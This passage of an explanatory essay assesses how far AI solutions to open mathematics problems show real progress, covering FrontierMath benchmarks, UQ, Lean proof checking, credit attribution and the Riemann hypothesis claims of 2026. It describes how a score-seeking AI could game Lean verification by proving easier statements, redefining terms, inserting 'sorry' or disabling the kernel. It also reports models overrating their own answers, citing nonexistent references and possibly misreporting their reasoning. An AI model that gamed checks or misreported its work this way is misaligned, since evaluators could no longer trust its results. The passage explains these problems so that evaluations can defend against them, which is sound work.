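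Epoch AI then gave other models four tries each. Gemini 3.1 Pro and a standard version of GPT-5.4 each succeeded twice, and Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded once. Three other models, including the older GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, failed all 12 of their tries. These runs suggest that the problem was solved because newer models had improved, rather than because someone had finally tried an AI on it.

Four months later, Epoch AI removed the problem and said that it did not meet the minimum standard, regardless of how the AI had solved it. Human Progress' *First AI solution on FrontierMath Open Problems* quotes an Epoch AI statement that the conjecture came from a 2019 paper by Brian and Larson, who had failed to prove it then and in several later attempts. There is a good case for the removal, because the July standard for the lowest tier requires a problem to be ten years old and two independent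 teams to have worked on it, and this one was seven years old with one known team.

But Epoch AI did change its standards after the fact. It had described the pilot as essentially a preregistration of how interesting the problems were, and had listed in advance the caveats that might apply to an AI solution, such as human help, overlooked earlier results and brute-force computing. The list didn't include a later change of mind about a problem's importance. Epoch AI removed two problems as too minor, and AI had already solved both.

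The fair remedy is to publish the original rating next to the revised one, so that readers can count the result either way. Under either rating, the solution is modest evidence of a decisive advance, because two people returning to a question over seven years is far less effort than the best people in a field trying for decades.

### Questions that nobody answered online

UQ, short for "unsolved questions", takes a much broader approach. Nie, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *UQ*, started with about three million unanswered questions from 80 Stack Exchange sites, where people post questions for other users to answer. They reduced these to 500 in three stages:

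1. Fixed rules kept questions that were at least two years old, had no answers and had attracted enough views and votes. This left 33,916.
2. One language model tried to answer each question, and another judged whether the question was clear, hard, objective and answerable in principle. This left 7,685.
3. People with doctoral-level training reviewed the remaining questions, and relied on the votes of the site's users for many subjects.

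Most of the 500 questions are about science and mathematics, but some ask about history, puzzles or half-remembered science-fiction books. One, posted in 2021, asks for the largest possible volume of a flat-faced solid whose edges have a total length of 1.

No verifier program can check such a mixture, so Nie and colleagues used language models to weed out wrong answers before people reviewed the rest. In their standard procedure, a model first guesses the question from the answer, then checks the facts and logic, and then judges whether the answer is correct and complete. It repeats each step three times, and the answer advances only if it passes every time.

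The researchers tested this kind of screening on 500 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, for which they had the official answers. Even in the strictest version, which required two models to agree, only 40% of the accepted answers were correct, and about three-quarters of the correct answers were rejected. With simpler methods, models overrated their own answers and those of models from the same company. Four different models ranked first depending on which screening method was used.

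For 144 of the 500 real questions, at least one model's answer passed the screening. People were able to check 91 of these and accepted 10, six of them in mathematics. Many of the wrong answers cited references that did not exist. Without human checking, a report could have claimed that AI had answered 29% of the unsolved questions, when the confirmed figure was 2%.

Progress since then has been slow. In June 2026 the leaderboard in UQ's *About Unsolved Questions* still showed ten solved questions and only nine models. GPT-5 passed the screening on 88 questions, more than any other model, but had no confirmed answers. Reviewers have checked only part of the material, so its answers may be unconfirmed because no one has reviewed them.

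Even a correct answer to a UQ question is weak evidence for a decisive advance. A question can go unanswered for years because the right specialist never saw it, and Nie and colleagues accept that somebody may have solved it elsewhere. Votes show that people wanted an answer, but not that anyone worked on one.

### Proofs that a computer can check

In Lean, a mathematician writes both a statement and its proof as code. A very simple example is

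```
theorem add_nothing (n : Nat) : n + 0 = n := rfl
```

The line names the theorem, introduces a natural number n and states that n + 0 = n. The proof after the := sign is the word "rfl", which means the two sides are equal by definition. If somebody changed the statement to n + 1 = n, Lean would reject the proof.

Longer proofs combine thousands of such steps, many of which rely on theorems in Mathlib, a large shared library. A small program called the kernel checks every step. A reader who trusts the kernel can know the theorem is true without following the argument.

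The reader still has to know what the theorem states. Google DeepMind maintains Formal Conjectures, a collection of unsolved problems written in Lean, which includes the order-668 Hadamard problem. The Lean statement asserts that there is a matrix with 668 rows and 668 columns that "is Hadamard", a term defined elsewhere in the file. Suppose the definition included the standard equation for the rows but left out the requirement that every entry be 1 or −1. A matrix with √668 along the diagonal and zeros everywhere else would then satisfy the definition, and Lean would accept this worthless solution.

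A system that wants a high score may also try to cheat. FrontierMath Erdős therefore uses Comparator, a checking program from the organisation that develops Lean. It works from a trusted copy of the problem and treats everything the AI submits as suspect. As Adamczewski and Bloom explain, it blocks several tricks:

- Proving a similar but easier statement. The submitted statement must be identical to the trusted one.
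- Redefining a term so that the statement becomes trivial. Every definition the statement depends on must match the trusted version.
- Assuming the conclusion. Lean lets an author write "sorry" in place of a missing proof, but Comparator permits only Lean's three standard axioms, and "sorry" adds another.
- Switching off the kernel. Comparator runs the whole proof through the kernel again, in an isolated environment that the AI can't reach.

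Lean also allows a benchmark to include general statements, not only objects that a program can test. FrontierMath Erdős accepts either a proof or a disproof of the conjecture.

### FrontierMath Erdős

Bloom's website listed 1,217 solved and unsolved Erdős problems in August 2026. For this benchmark he picked only open problems whose solution would deserve a paper in a high-level journal if a person had found it. Most of those he picked had received much attention over several decades. According to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), he estimated that AI had previously solved only three to five Erdős problems of this calibre.

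Some of the 68 statements are related. Three concern the fewest colours needed to colour the plane so that no two points exactly one unit apart have the same colour. The answer is known to be 5, 6 or 7, and each possibility has its own entry, so a system that proved one would also disprove the other two. Seven are about Sidon sets, which are sets of numbers in which every pair has a different sum, and a single insight might conceivably solve all seven.

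Each model worked alone with no internet access. It had mathematical software, an offline library of 476,000 papers dated up to 2022 and a tool that showed how much of its budget remained. GPT-6 Astra's two solutions cost $218 and $247 and took 15 and 16 hours. The standard error of a score based on n problems is roughly

√(p × (1 − p) / n)

Astra solved 2 of the 68 problems, or 3%. The standard error is about 2 percentage points, so this score is very uncertain. A model with a true solve rate of 2/68 would score zero about 13% of the time. The percentages alone are therefore weak evidence that Astra is better than the four models that solved nothing.

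Repeated attempts provide stronger evidence. In Epoch AI's less systematic trials, Astra solved one of its two problems in all six attempts and the other in all four, always for less than $300. Another model with Astra's ability would almost certainly have solved both, but all four other models failed on both. Comparing models problem by problem can therefore show differences in ability that are not clear from the percentage of problems each model solved.

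Across all its attempts, Astra solved five of the 68 problems, at a total cost of more than $220,000. The benchmark run produced two solutions for about $20,000, or $10,000 each, while the three additional solutions cost roughly $67,000 each. Most of that money went to failed attempts. Epoch AI made 172 attempts on 56 of the unsolved problems, two to five per problem, and none succeeded.

The most striking of the three is a question Erdős posed in 1931 about sets of n positive whole numbers in which every selection has a different total. He asked how small the largest number in such a set can be. The powers of two 1, 2, 4 and 8 work, but so do 3, 5, 6 and 7, which have a smaller maximum. Erdős conjectured that the maximum is always at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. Before 2026 the best construction reached about 22% of 2ⁿ. Astra disproved the conjecture by showing that the fraction can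 be made as small as anyone likes.

That solution also shows how much a score can depend on the budget. Astra's prices were not public at the time, so Epoch AI's harness charged it at an older model's rates, which gave its attempts nearly twice the intended budget. In the main run, Astra disproved Erdős's conjecture for $405 at its real prices. Epoch AI later excluded the result because it exceeded the $300 limit. With a $500 limit, the score would have been at least 4.4%.

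Another of the five, the Erdős–Sós conjecture of 1962, concerns how many connections a network needs before it must contain every branching pattern of a given size. Adamczewski and Bloom call its proof surprisingly short and elegant. The shortness doesn't count against the result under the working definition of a decisive advance, because specialists had proved many special cases and still missed the general argument. But it does suggest that some famous problems remain open because nobody has tried the right approach.

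According to Adamczewski and Bloom's benchmark, 17 of the 68 problems (25%) had been solved by 29 October, many of them in a large release of proofs from OpenAI that month. This figure counts solutions by anyone, with or without AI and regardless of cost or number of attempts, so it isn't a score for any system. It is still informative because Bloom fixed the list before the solutions appeared and nobody could leave out the failures.

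### Why the solve rate matters more than the headline

Suppose a developer runs a system on all 652 open Erdős problems, and it has a 1% chance of solving each. It will solve 6 or 7 on average. If the work takes a year and the developer announces each solution as it arrives without mentioning the failures, the system could make headlines about every eight weeks despite failing on 99% of the problems.

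The earlier example of Bayes' theorem gave a lesser system a 2% chance of solving a particular famous problem, which made a solution very strong evidence. That no longer holds if the developer can pick the problem afterwards. With 652 problems and a 1% chance on each, the probability of at least one success is

1 − 0.99^652 ≈ 99.9%

In a broad search of the Erdős problems, a system that had decisively surpassed mathematicians would almost certainly solve at least one, but so would a capable system that had not. The likelihood ratio is therefore close to 1, and news that AI has solved "an Erdős problem" should barely change the views of anyone who expected such a search. How many problems it solved, and which ones, would still be informative.

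In January 2026 Tao estimated that 1–2% of the open Erdős problems were simple enough for the AI tools of the time to solve with little human help (The Decoder, *Terence Tao says GPT-5.2 Pro cracked an Erdős problem*). Paata Ivanisvili and Mehmet Mars Seven compiled a database of attempts that showed a similar success rate, mostly on the easier problems (The Decoder, *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem*).

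Solve rates can only be compared when the problems and the budgets are similar. Astra's 3% in September is only slightly higher than those figures, but Bloom had chosen the problems for their difficulty and interest. Solving 3% of the hardest tenth of a list is a far greater achievement than solving 2% of the whole list.

Counting the solutions can be difficult too. Adamczewski and Bloom describe a project by George Tsoukalas and colleagues, who ran a proof-finding system on all 353 Erdős statements then available in Formal Conjectures. It resolved nine, or 2.5%. Those nine statements belonged to seven problems, of which only four were clear-cut. In some of the others, the system had settled only a part or variant, and the main problem remained open.

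A fixed list of problems prevents selective reporting only if everyone who uses it reports every attempt. Epoch AI sells access to the verifiers for FrontierMath: Open Problems, and OpenAI is the only buyer so far. Buyers must tell Epoch AI about any success, but the published condition does not cover failures. A company could try thousands of times, and the public would learn only about the attempts that worked.

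Evaluators should also test older systems on the same problems. In May 2026 OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which is about how many pairs of points can be exactly one unit apart. The Intrinsic Perspective's *But Dumbo could already fly?* objected that OpenAI had not shown that earlier models would fail. A mathematician had got the same result from ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, which was already on sale. The disproof was no less impressive, but it was poor evidence that the new model was a sudden jump in ability.

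AI's results could also be compared with what people would have solved without it. Mathematicians often solve open problems, and they solved one of the candidates for FrontierMath: Open Problems while Epoch AI was still preparing the expanded set. If AI solved ten problems in a year, the result would mean much less if people working without it would have solved eight from the same list than if they would have solved none.

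### The burden of writing proofs in Lean

A system can find a correct proof and still score zero on FrontierMath Erdős if it fails to write the proof in Lean. The effort this takes varies enormously. OpenAI's disproof of the unit distance conjecture took 18 pages of ordinary mathematics, but the Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mainly because the argument used a deep theorem that nobody had yet added to Lean's library. Reservoir's *FrontierMath Ramsey Hypergraphs in Lean* describes a Lean version of the hypergraph result that is about 6,300 lines long.

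A 3% score is therefore best read as the share of problems that Astra could both solve and formalise for $300. It may have had correct ideas for more of them. Requiring formal proofs also favours short, elementary arguments, since a proof that uses only what is in Mathlib is much cheaper to write than one that needs a whole theory formalised first.

This is one reason Epoch AI chose separate verifiers for its other benchmark. A system that finds the right matrix gets credit even if it can't explain why the matrix works. Bloom helped select both sets and considers them complementary, because one lets a system explore freely and the other covers statements that need a proof. A system that did well on both would be hard to dismiss as good only at searching for objects or only at Lean.

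### What a failure shows

Epoch AI estimates that between 10% and 40% of the problems in FrontierMath: Open Problems have no solution that the verifier could accept, because the required object either doesn't exist or is too large to check. If the share is 40%, and a system that had decisively surpassed mathematicians would solve one in five of the solvable problems, that system would fail on a given problem 88% of the time. If a lesser system would solve none, a judge who initially put the probability of a decisive advance at 20% would lower it only to 18% after one failure.

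If 30 of the 50 problems were solvable, the stronger system would have about 1 chance in 800 of missing them all, assuming that success on one problem is independent of success on another. That assumption makes the chance look too small, but a score of zero on the whole set would still count heavily against the claim. It is safest to draw a separate conclusion for each tier, as Epoch AI recommends, because AI might solve several moderately interesting problems but no breakthroughs.

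On FrontierMath Erdős, a failure can also result from the budget or the Lean requirement. The benchmark also gives no credit for showing that a conjecture would imply the answer to another famous open problem, though mathematicians often regard such a result as the most that can be said about a question until someone solves the harder problem.

Litt points out that some of the problems in FrontierMath: Open Problems may be unanswerable, so nobody will know when the benchmark is saturated. He expects a burst of solutions followed by a lull, which could mean either that the systems have reached their limit or that the remaining problems have no solutions.

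## Deciding how much of a solution was the machine's work

A correct answer to an open problem is evidence about a machine only to the extent that the machine supplied what people had been missing. In the earlier example, solving a famous problem had a likelihood ratio of 25, which raised the judge's probability of a decisive advance from 20% to 86%. With a specialist steering, a system that had decisively surpassed mathematicians might succeed 80% of the time and a lesser one 20%. The likelihood ratio would then be 4, and the judge's probability would rise only to 50%.

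Four other things could explain a solution credited to an AI system. People may have guided the system, someone may already have published the answer, an ordinary search program may have done most of the solving, or the idea may have come from people who had not yet published it.

### Answers already in the literature

In October 2025 the mathematician Mark Sellke wrote that GPT-5 had picked out ten Erdős problems that a website listed as "open", and had made partial progress on eleven more. Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice president for science, then announced that the model had "just found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems". eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype* quotes both posts. According to The Decoder, other OpenAI researchers repeated the claim.

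Bloom, who runs the website that lists the problems, called Weil's post "a dramatic misrepresentation", and Weil later deleted it. GPT-5 had found published papers that solved the problems. Slashdot quotes Bloom as saying that "open" on his website meant only that he was unaware of a paper with a solution.

GPT-5's search turned up papers that the list's curator had missed. Olson (2025) understated this in *OpenAI's 'Breakthrough' Is a Sobering Reality Check* by writing that the model had simply scraped answers off the internet. But the people who wrote those papers had found the solutions, so the episode was not evidence that GPT-5 could do mathematics that people could not.

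The mistake is easy to make with obscure problems. Quanta Magazine reports that 111 problems on Bloom's list went from "open" to "solved" between the start of 2024 and August 2025, and that people had solved some of them years earlier. Specialists can miss the answer to a minor question when it appears in a paper about something else, though they would hardly overlook a published proof of a famous conjecture.

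Evaluators can catch such cases by searching the literature again once a system has produced an answer, because the answer shows which methods and terms to look for. Such a search found the nearly identical earlier proof for question 9 of First Proof. Evaluators can also restrict what the system can read, as FrontierMath Erdős does with its offline library of papers up to 2022. They still need to search the literature, though, because a model may draw on a paper from its training data.

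Partial overlap with existing work is harder to judge. When Epoch AI launched FrontierMath: Open Problems, it warned that an existing result might already solve most of a problem without the specialists knowing. A solution that relied on such a result would be much weaker evidence of progress in AI. Epoch AI made an exception for systems that adapt known results in new ways, because human mathematicians do much of their work that way.

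### The polynomial for M23

Epoch AI had to judge human guidance in two cases on consecutive days in August 2026. The first was the Mathieu group M23 problem, which is to find a polynomial whose roots have a particular pattern of symmetries.

The roots of a polynomial are the numbers that make it zero. The roots of x² − 2, for example, are √2 and −√2. If they change places, every true equation that relates them using only fractions, such as √2 + (−√2) = 0, stays true. A polynomial's Galois group is the collection of all rearrangements of its roots that keep such equations true.

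The polynomial (x² − 2)(x² − 3) has four roots: √2, −√2, √3 and −√3. There are 24 ways to rearrange them, but only four qualify here. Sending √2 to √3, for instance, would turn the true equation √2 × √2 = 2 into the false equation √3 × √3 = 2.

The inverse Galois problem is to find a polynomial that matches a given group of rearrangements. M23 consists of 10,200,960 of the roughly 26 billion trillion possible rearrangements of 23 objects. It is one of the 26 sporadic groups, which are basic building blocks of symmetry that don't belong to any infinite family. Between 1984 and 1989, researchers solved the problem for the other 25. For M23, they found only polynomials whose coefficients involved numbers such as √−23 instead of ordinary fractions.

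Epoch AI's *Inverse Galois* estimated that five to ten mathematicians had made serious attempts, and guessed that an expert would need 3–12 months. Huang, Jackson and colleagues (2026), in *The Mathieu group M23 is a Galois group over Q*, solved it about 11 weeks after starting work at a workshop in late May. They proceeded roughly as follows:

1. They looked for a family of polynomials that depend on a number t, since a suitable family would contain infinitely many examples. Such families correspond to curves, which mathematicians classify by how the roots change places as t moves around certain special points.
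2. They counted the possible curves for 86 combinations of three such changes. The standard method works when there is exactly one curve, but no combination had exactly one.
3. They chose the combination with the fewest curves above zero, which had seven, and computed those curves numerically with existing software. The underlying algorithm dates from 2014.
4. One might expect the seven curves to be algebraic relatives of each other, as √2 and −√2 are. In that case none of them would have a description that used only fractions. Six were relatives, but the seventh stood alone and had such a description. The team has no conceptual explanation for this.
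5. They turned the seventh curve into a polynomial and proved that its Galois group is M23, using conventional algebra software without AI.

Constructing the polynomials took 11 hours on one core of a desktop processor, so people already had enough computing power to do it. They seem to have lacked a reason to look at this combination, or the time for a difficult calculation that would probably yield nothing useful.

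The team used several versions of Claude and ChatGPT. In the first version of the paper, from August, Huang and colleagues said they used AI to test hypotheses, rule out other approaches and devise computational strategies, among other uses. The October version omits those three. It describes AI as a tool that made the computations much faster, and credits the human team with the key strategic decisions and the conceptual analysis. Both versions may be accurate, since a model can propose a strategy that people then choose. But a reader of the August version would attribute more of the work to AI, and only the team's conversations with the models could show how much it did.

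Epoch AI credited the solution to humans on 11 August. Its rule was to credit AI only if AI had unambiguously contributed the core ideas, and it relied heavily on the researchers' own account. One researcher had said it would probably be "practically impossible to draw a sharp line" between the human and AI reasoning. Another had said that some of the most important decisions were clearly human mathematical judgements.

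The decision was reasonable for a benchmark meant to show what AI can do, because it put the burden of proof on the claim that AI deserved credit. But it doesn't establish that people supplied all the core ideas, because Epoch AI had only two labels and had to record an unclear case as a human solution.

### The matrix and the new label

The second case was the Hadamard matrix of order 668, a grid of plus and minus signs that anyone can check in seconds. Alpoge had posted it on X as the product of "weekend fun" with two other people and Claude. According to Nechita, Alpoge also announced matrices for all the other missing orders up to 2000. Alpoge did not explain how they had found them. Epoch AI credited the matrix to AI on 12 August, but said it would revise the decision if further reports showed that people had contributed significantly to the core mathematical ideas.

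The two decisions are somewhat inconsistent, and they show that a rule based on what researchers choose to disclose can reward those who disclose less. The M23 team explained its method in detail, and Epoch AI counted the uncertainty about who did what against AI. Epoch AI provisionally gave AI the credit for the Hadamard result, although that team didn't explain its method at all. Epoch AI followed the announcement in both cases, but the Hadamard announcement came from an employee of Anthropic, the company that makes Claude.

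On 16 September Epoch AI introduced a third label, "human + AI", for problems that AI was instrumental in solving but did not solve autonomously. By then it had seen people solve several problems by directing AI step by step, and they would probably have failed without AI. Epoch AI relabelled several problems but did not name them in its log. The log had no later entry as of 27 November, so the credit for the Hadamard matrix had apparently remained provisional for more than three months.

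Epoch AI also recommended that anyone who needs a simple split between humans and AI should count "human + AI" solutions as AI solutions. Before September, it had counted these collaborations as human. A chart that mixed the two rules would show a jump in AI's achievements that came partly from relabelling, so the earlier cases need the new labels too.

### What a prompt can contribute

Sometimes the person involved is unlikely to have supplied the main idea. Liam Price, who helped get the hypergraph solution from GPT-5.4 Pro, also used ChatGPT to prove a 60-year-old conjecture. According to Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem*, he is 23 and has no advanced mathematical training, and the proof used a method that no human had thought of. This is good evidence that the method came from the model, but it gives little information about how many attempts he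 made or how he chose between them.

The prompts are better evidence. In July 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview had found attacks on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and on a weakened version of AES, a widely used cipher. One researcher worked with Claude for a week on the HAWK attack. Another built a harness in which, Anthropic says, Claude found the AES attack fully autonomously.

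Willison (2026) quotes some of the prompts that Anthropic published. Many just tell the model to keep going or not to switch to an easier target. One includes the complaint that models "tend to think it is impossible to solve so they don't try". Messages like these contain no cryptography, and a simple program could send them. But another prompt suggests a particular version of AES to attack, and choosing a promising target is part of research.

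The amount of text a person writes is a poor measure of their contribution. The M23 team could have stated its choice among 86 combinations in a few words, yet the rest of the work depended on that choice. Someone could also write pages of encouragement without adding anything to the mathematics.

The best test is to repeat the work without the person. A program gives the model the original problem, tells it to continue whenever it stops, and offers no other help. If the model still finds the solution, the human guidance was unnecessary. The test has to happen before the solution appears online or in training data, or the model may only be repeating it. Epoch AI did something close to this for the hypergraph problem when it ran several models in its standard harness. Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath* mentions that a third person, Geby Jaff, got a solution soon after Barreto and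 Price, and that Epoch AI published the full original conversation.

### Conventional computing

A language model may also write a search program that does most of the problem-solving. Epoch AI gave the example of a model that suggests an efficient search algorithm, which a company then runs on a supercomputer for a month. The problem could then be solved with less mathematical insight than expected. Epoch AI had chosen problems that brute force was unlikely to solve, but few had been tried with industrial-scale computing.

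The Hadamard problem shows how insight and computing can substitute for each other. One well-known shortcut builds the whole matrix from four lists of 167 signs each, which leaves 4 × 167 = 668 signs to choose. That reduces the number of possibilities from a 134,327-digit number to a 202-digit one. There are still far too many to try one by one, but each further restriction on the lists shrinks the search, until a large enough computer can finish it.

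Nechita's rough guess is that the Anthropic team combined new ideas with a very strong model, a lot of computing, and a harness that kept improving candidates until one was exact. If so, the machine's share of the credit depends on how much each of these contributed. A judge would want to see the search program and know how long it ran. Running the best earlier human-written program with the same computing power would then show whether the new ideas were necessary. The M23 computation took 11 hours on a desktop processor, which already rules out a supercomputer search as the explanation.

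Epoch AI published five caveats before AI had solved any of its problems. They covered conventional computing, the division of labour between people and AI, prior literature, faulty verifiers, and the possibility that AI is unusually good at problems a program can check. On the division of labour, Epoch AI described a common pattern in which the AI works out examples and a person generalises them. It said a solution would be stronger evidence of progress if the AI had done more of the conceptual work.

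Writing caveats in advance matters because people can nearly always find a reason to dismiss or excuse a result once they have seen it. A sceptic may decide that a search was too long, while the developer decides that a hint was too small to count. If the caveats were written before the solution appeared, neither side can have tailored them to it.

However, Epoch AI did not say in January how much human help would be too much. It had to decide that after seeing actual solutions, and then changed the categories a month later. Stricter caveats would have included the labels for a few hypothetical cases, such as a team that uses AI for strategy and code but makes the final decisions itself.

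### Unpublished human work

A literature search cannot find unpublished work. For example, a company might announce that its model helped discover a new enzyme system, and a university group might reply that it had studied the system for years and had shared its unpublished findings with the model.

Both statements could be true, since "helped discover" leaves room for other people's work. The model might have contributed something the group had missed, which would be some evidence of an ability beyond the specialists'. It might instead have repeated the group's findings, which would show only that the chatbot had passed information from one set of researchers to another.

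To help settle a dispute like this, the group could produce its dated laboratory notes, and the company could check whether the model had access to the group's conversations during the work or was trained on them. A version of the model that never had access to those conversations could then attempt the same task. If it reached the same finding from public data alone, the group's work would not explain its success, although the group might still deserve credit for making the finding first.

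Outsiders can't make most of these checks because the company holds the records. Researchers can protect themselves by depositing an encrypted, dated copy of their results before discussing them with a chatbot, much as the First Proof team did with its answers. The deposit would prove what they knew by that date without revealing the results.

### The record a judge should ask for

In June 2026, according to Fortune (2026), 16 researchers from 15 universities published the Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics, which calls for safeguards on transparency, attribution and peer review. For a judge who has to decide what a solution shows about AI, the most useful records are these:

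| Record | What it helps to decide |
|---|---|
| Every prompt, with its date | Whether people supplied ideas, chose the target or only told the model to continue |
| Full transcripts, with the papers and files the model opened | Where the key idea first appeared |
| Failed runs | How often the system succeeds, and whether a person had to pick out the correct answer |
| Cost and running time, with the model separate from other programs | How much conventional search contributed |
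| Human edits to the answer | Whether people repaired gaps in the argument |
| Earlier notes by the people involved | Whether they already had the idea |

Failed runs matter for attribution as well as for the solve rate. If a system produces 100 attempted proofs and only one is correct, a specialist who reads all 100 to find it contributes judgement that the system lacked. If Lean rejects the other 99 instead, nobody has to supply that judgement, and the proof can fairly be credited to the system, although it took 100 attempts.

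Companies can supply much of this information when they choose to. For a result on the Riemann zeta function in August 2026, Anthropic published Claude's paper, a formal version, a shorter proof by its staff, detailed transcripts and Claude's explanation of how it reached the result. It also disclosed that the model had needed "some encouraging prompts". The transcripts are better evidence than the explanation, because a model writes its explanation afterwards and may misreport what it did. Anthropic also reported that the two attacks on cryptography cost roughly $100,000 each.

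When there is no such record, as with the Hadamard matrix, the safest description is that people and an AI system solved the problem together in unknown proportions.

### If people alone would have failed

Some people think it doesn't matter how the work was divided. They argue that if mathematicians failed for decades and then succeeded once they had AI, the AI made the difference, regardless of who wrote the key step. Epoch AI added its "human + AI" label for a similar reason.

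The argument is right for some purposes. The designers of HAWK need to know that an attack exists, and it makes no difference to them whether Claude or the researcher thought of it. A government that wants to know what a skilled team can now do should test the team with its AI tools.

A tool can be indispensable without surpassing its users. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough for any flat map, which mathematicians had been trying to prove for more than a century. They used a computer to check well over a thousand cases, which they could not have done by hand. Few would say that their computer had surpassed mathematicians, because Appel and Haken had worked out which cases it needed to check.

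It is also hard to know whether people would have failed without AI. The M23 team used an algorithm from 2014 and a desktop computer, so another team might have reached the same curve without AI. Huang and colleagues say AI made their computations faster and gave them more confidence to tackle difficult problems. The speed and confidence may both have been essential in practice, but neither is an idea that mathematicians were unable to have.

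A full comparison would have people alone, AI alone, and people with AI work on the same problem. If only people with AI succeed, the result doesn't meet the working definition of a decisive advance, which requires AI alone to succeed where people alone have failed. On M23, people had failed, and the models that Epoch AI tried in January made little progress on any of the pilot problems. The newer models might have succeeded without the six mathematicians, but a fair test is no longer possible because the polynomial is now public.

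The difference also matters in practice. If every solution needs six specialists to direct the work, the number of specialists limits how many problems AI can help solve. A system that solves them alone doesn't have that limit, because its owner can run as many copies as the budget allows.

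## The Riemann hypothesis and other famous problems of autumn 2026

In March 2026, an AI's solution to a modest problem about hypergraphs made the news. By early December, outside specialists had certified a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that a mathematician and an AI system had found together, and AI companies had claimed solutions to several other famous problems.

### From one disproof to hundreds of results

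The run began in May with the unit distance conjecture. In 1946 Erdős asked how many pairs among n points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. A carefully scaled square grid gives slightly more than n pairs. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does much better, so that the number of pairs always grows more slowly than n raised to any fixed power greater than 1. OpenAI's model disproved this by finding arrangements in which the number grows at least as fast as such a power. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* lists five later papers that use ideas from the disproof, including one by Bloom and three colleagues that refutes a well-known conjecture about sums and products of real numbers.

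In August OpenAI published ten more results, from an early version of GPT-6 Astra. Each problem had been open for at least ten years, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says its next model, Astra, has solved ten open problems*. OpenAI said the computing needed to find the solutions cost roughly $2,000 in total. It also said the model produced the mathematical arguments and people helped turn them into manuscripts and Lean code.

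The $2,000 apparently leaves out failed attempts. *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes Noam Brown of OpenAI as saying that the company had also tried other major problems without success, though without spending much on each. Levent Alpöge of Anthropic gave Claude Fable the same ten problems with a generic prompt and no internet access, and it solved five within a day. As with the unit distance conjecture, a model that was already available could do much of what the new one had done.

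A specialist had tried hard to solve at least one of the ten problems and failed. The problem is how quickly two players' chance of winning every copy of a game falls when they play n copies at once, if their chance of winning a single copy is below 100%. Henry Yuen spent a couple of years on the version in which the players share quantum particles. In 2016 he proved that the chance falls at least as fast as an inverse power of n, but he could not show that it falls exponentially. Astra's proof builds on his paper and establishes the exponential rate. A month earlier, Yuen had tried GPT-5.5 on the problem, and it had made little progress.

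On 6 October OpenAI released the output of a much larger evaluation, in which it had given an unnamed model about 4,000 problems. The output included 722 manuscripts, which OpenAI sorted into 372 families, so some reports count 722 results and others 372. A family may contain a main result, companion arguments, consequences and alternative proofs, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. Neither number is a count of solved problems, although ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Says Unreleased AI Model Has Solved 372 Maths Problems* (2026) treats 372 as one. OpenAI claimed solutions to some problems and only "significant progress" on others. If every family had solved exactly one of the 4,000 problems, the solve rate would be 9.3%.

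Nearly all the results came from one agent answering one prompt, according to The Indian Express's *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*, which cites Scientific American. That leaves little room for a person to steer the work step by step. But OpenAI did not publish the prompts, and it warned that manuscripts without a Lean version could contain errors. International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* lists some famous problems among the claims, including the free group factor problem, which dates from the 1940s, and a weak form of the Riemann hypothesis.

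### What the hypothesis says

Prime numbers, such as 2, 3, 5, 7 and 11, become rarer as numbers get larger. In 1896 mathematicians proved a formula that estimates how many primes there are below any given number. For one million, the usual estimate is about 78,627 and the true count is 78,498, a difference of 129. The Riemann hypothesis concerns how large this difference can get.

In 1859 Bernhard Riemann tied the question to the zeta function, which for numbers s greater than 1 is

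ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + 1/4^s + …

Mathematicians extend the function to complex numbers, which have two parts and correspond to points on a plane. The extended function equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and at infinitely many other points. Riemann's hypothesis is that all those other points lie on the vertical line where the number's first part, called its real part, is 1/2.

If he was right, the primes stray from the estimate as little as they possibly can. For any x above 2,657, the hypothesis guarantees that

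error < √x × ln(x) / (8π)

which for one million comes to about 550. Computers had already confirmed that trillions of zeros lie on the line, as Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* reports, but that leaves infinitely many unchecked.

OpenAI's October claim, the "quasi-Riemann hypothesis", is that no zero has a real part above 7/8. Ignoring smaller factors, this allows an error of about 10²¹ in estimating the number of primes below 10²⁴, while the full hypothesis allows an error of about 10¹². Even so, nobody had previously proved that the real parts stay below any fixed number less than 1. In Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge*, Jonathan Keating of the University of Oxford called the quasi-Riemann proof "a colossal shock" and the full proof several orders of magnitude more shocking. The full proof also confirms the October statement, because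 the full hypothesis implies it.

### What Alpöge and Claude each did

In August, Anthropic reported that an unreleased version of Claude, when asked to prove the Riemann hypothesis, had failed but had produced a lesser result about the zeta function. According to Scientific American's *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem*, the hypothesis itself was no closer to a solution.

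On 20 November Alpöge posted a four-page note announcing a proof of the hypothesis and of a generalised version for Dirichlet L-functions. These relatives of the zeta function describe, for example, how many primes end in 3 and how many in 7. His timeline begins with an OpenAI result of 6 October and ends on 16 November. According to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the decisive step came late on 15 November, and he then asked Anthropic's chief executive whether he could announce the proof, because the company was about to sell shares to the public.

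Alpöge says he chose the approach. He had seen two quite different ideas work together in a simplified problem, and he guided Claude to a setting where the same combination might work on the real one. From there, he wrote, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line."

He gives one example. The proof descends from a method that Sergei Stepanov used to prove a version of the hypothesis for a different kind of number system. The method limits how many points of some kind can exist:

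1. A polynomial of degree d has at most d zeros, counting repeated zeros as many times as they occur.
2. Suppose somebody constructs a polynomial that has a zero repeated m times at every point of interest.
3. Then there can be at most d/m such points, and the limit gets tighter as m grows.

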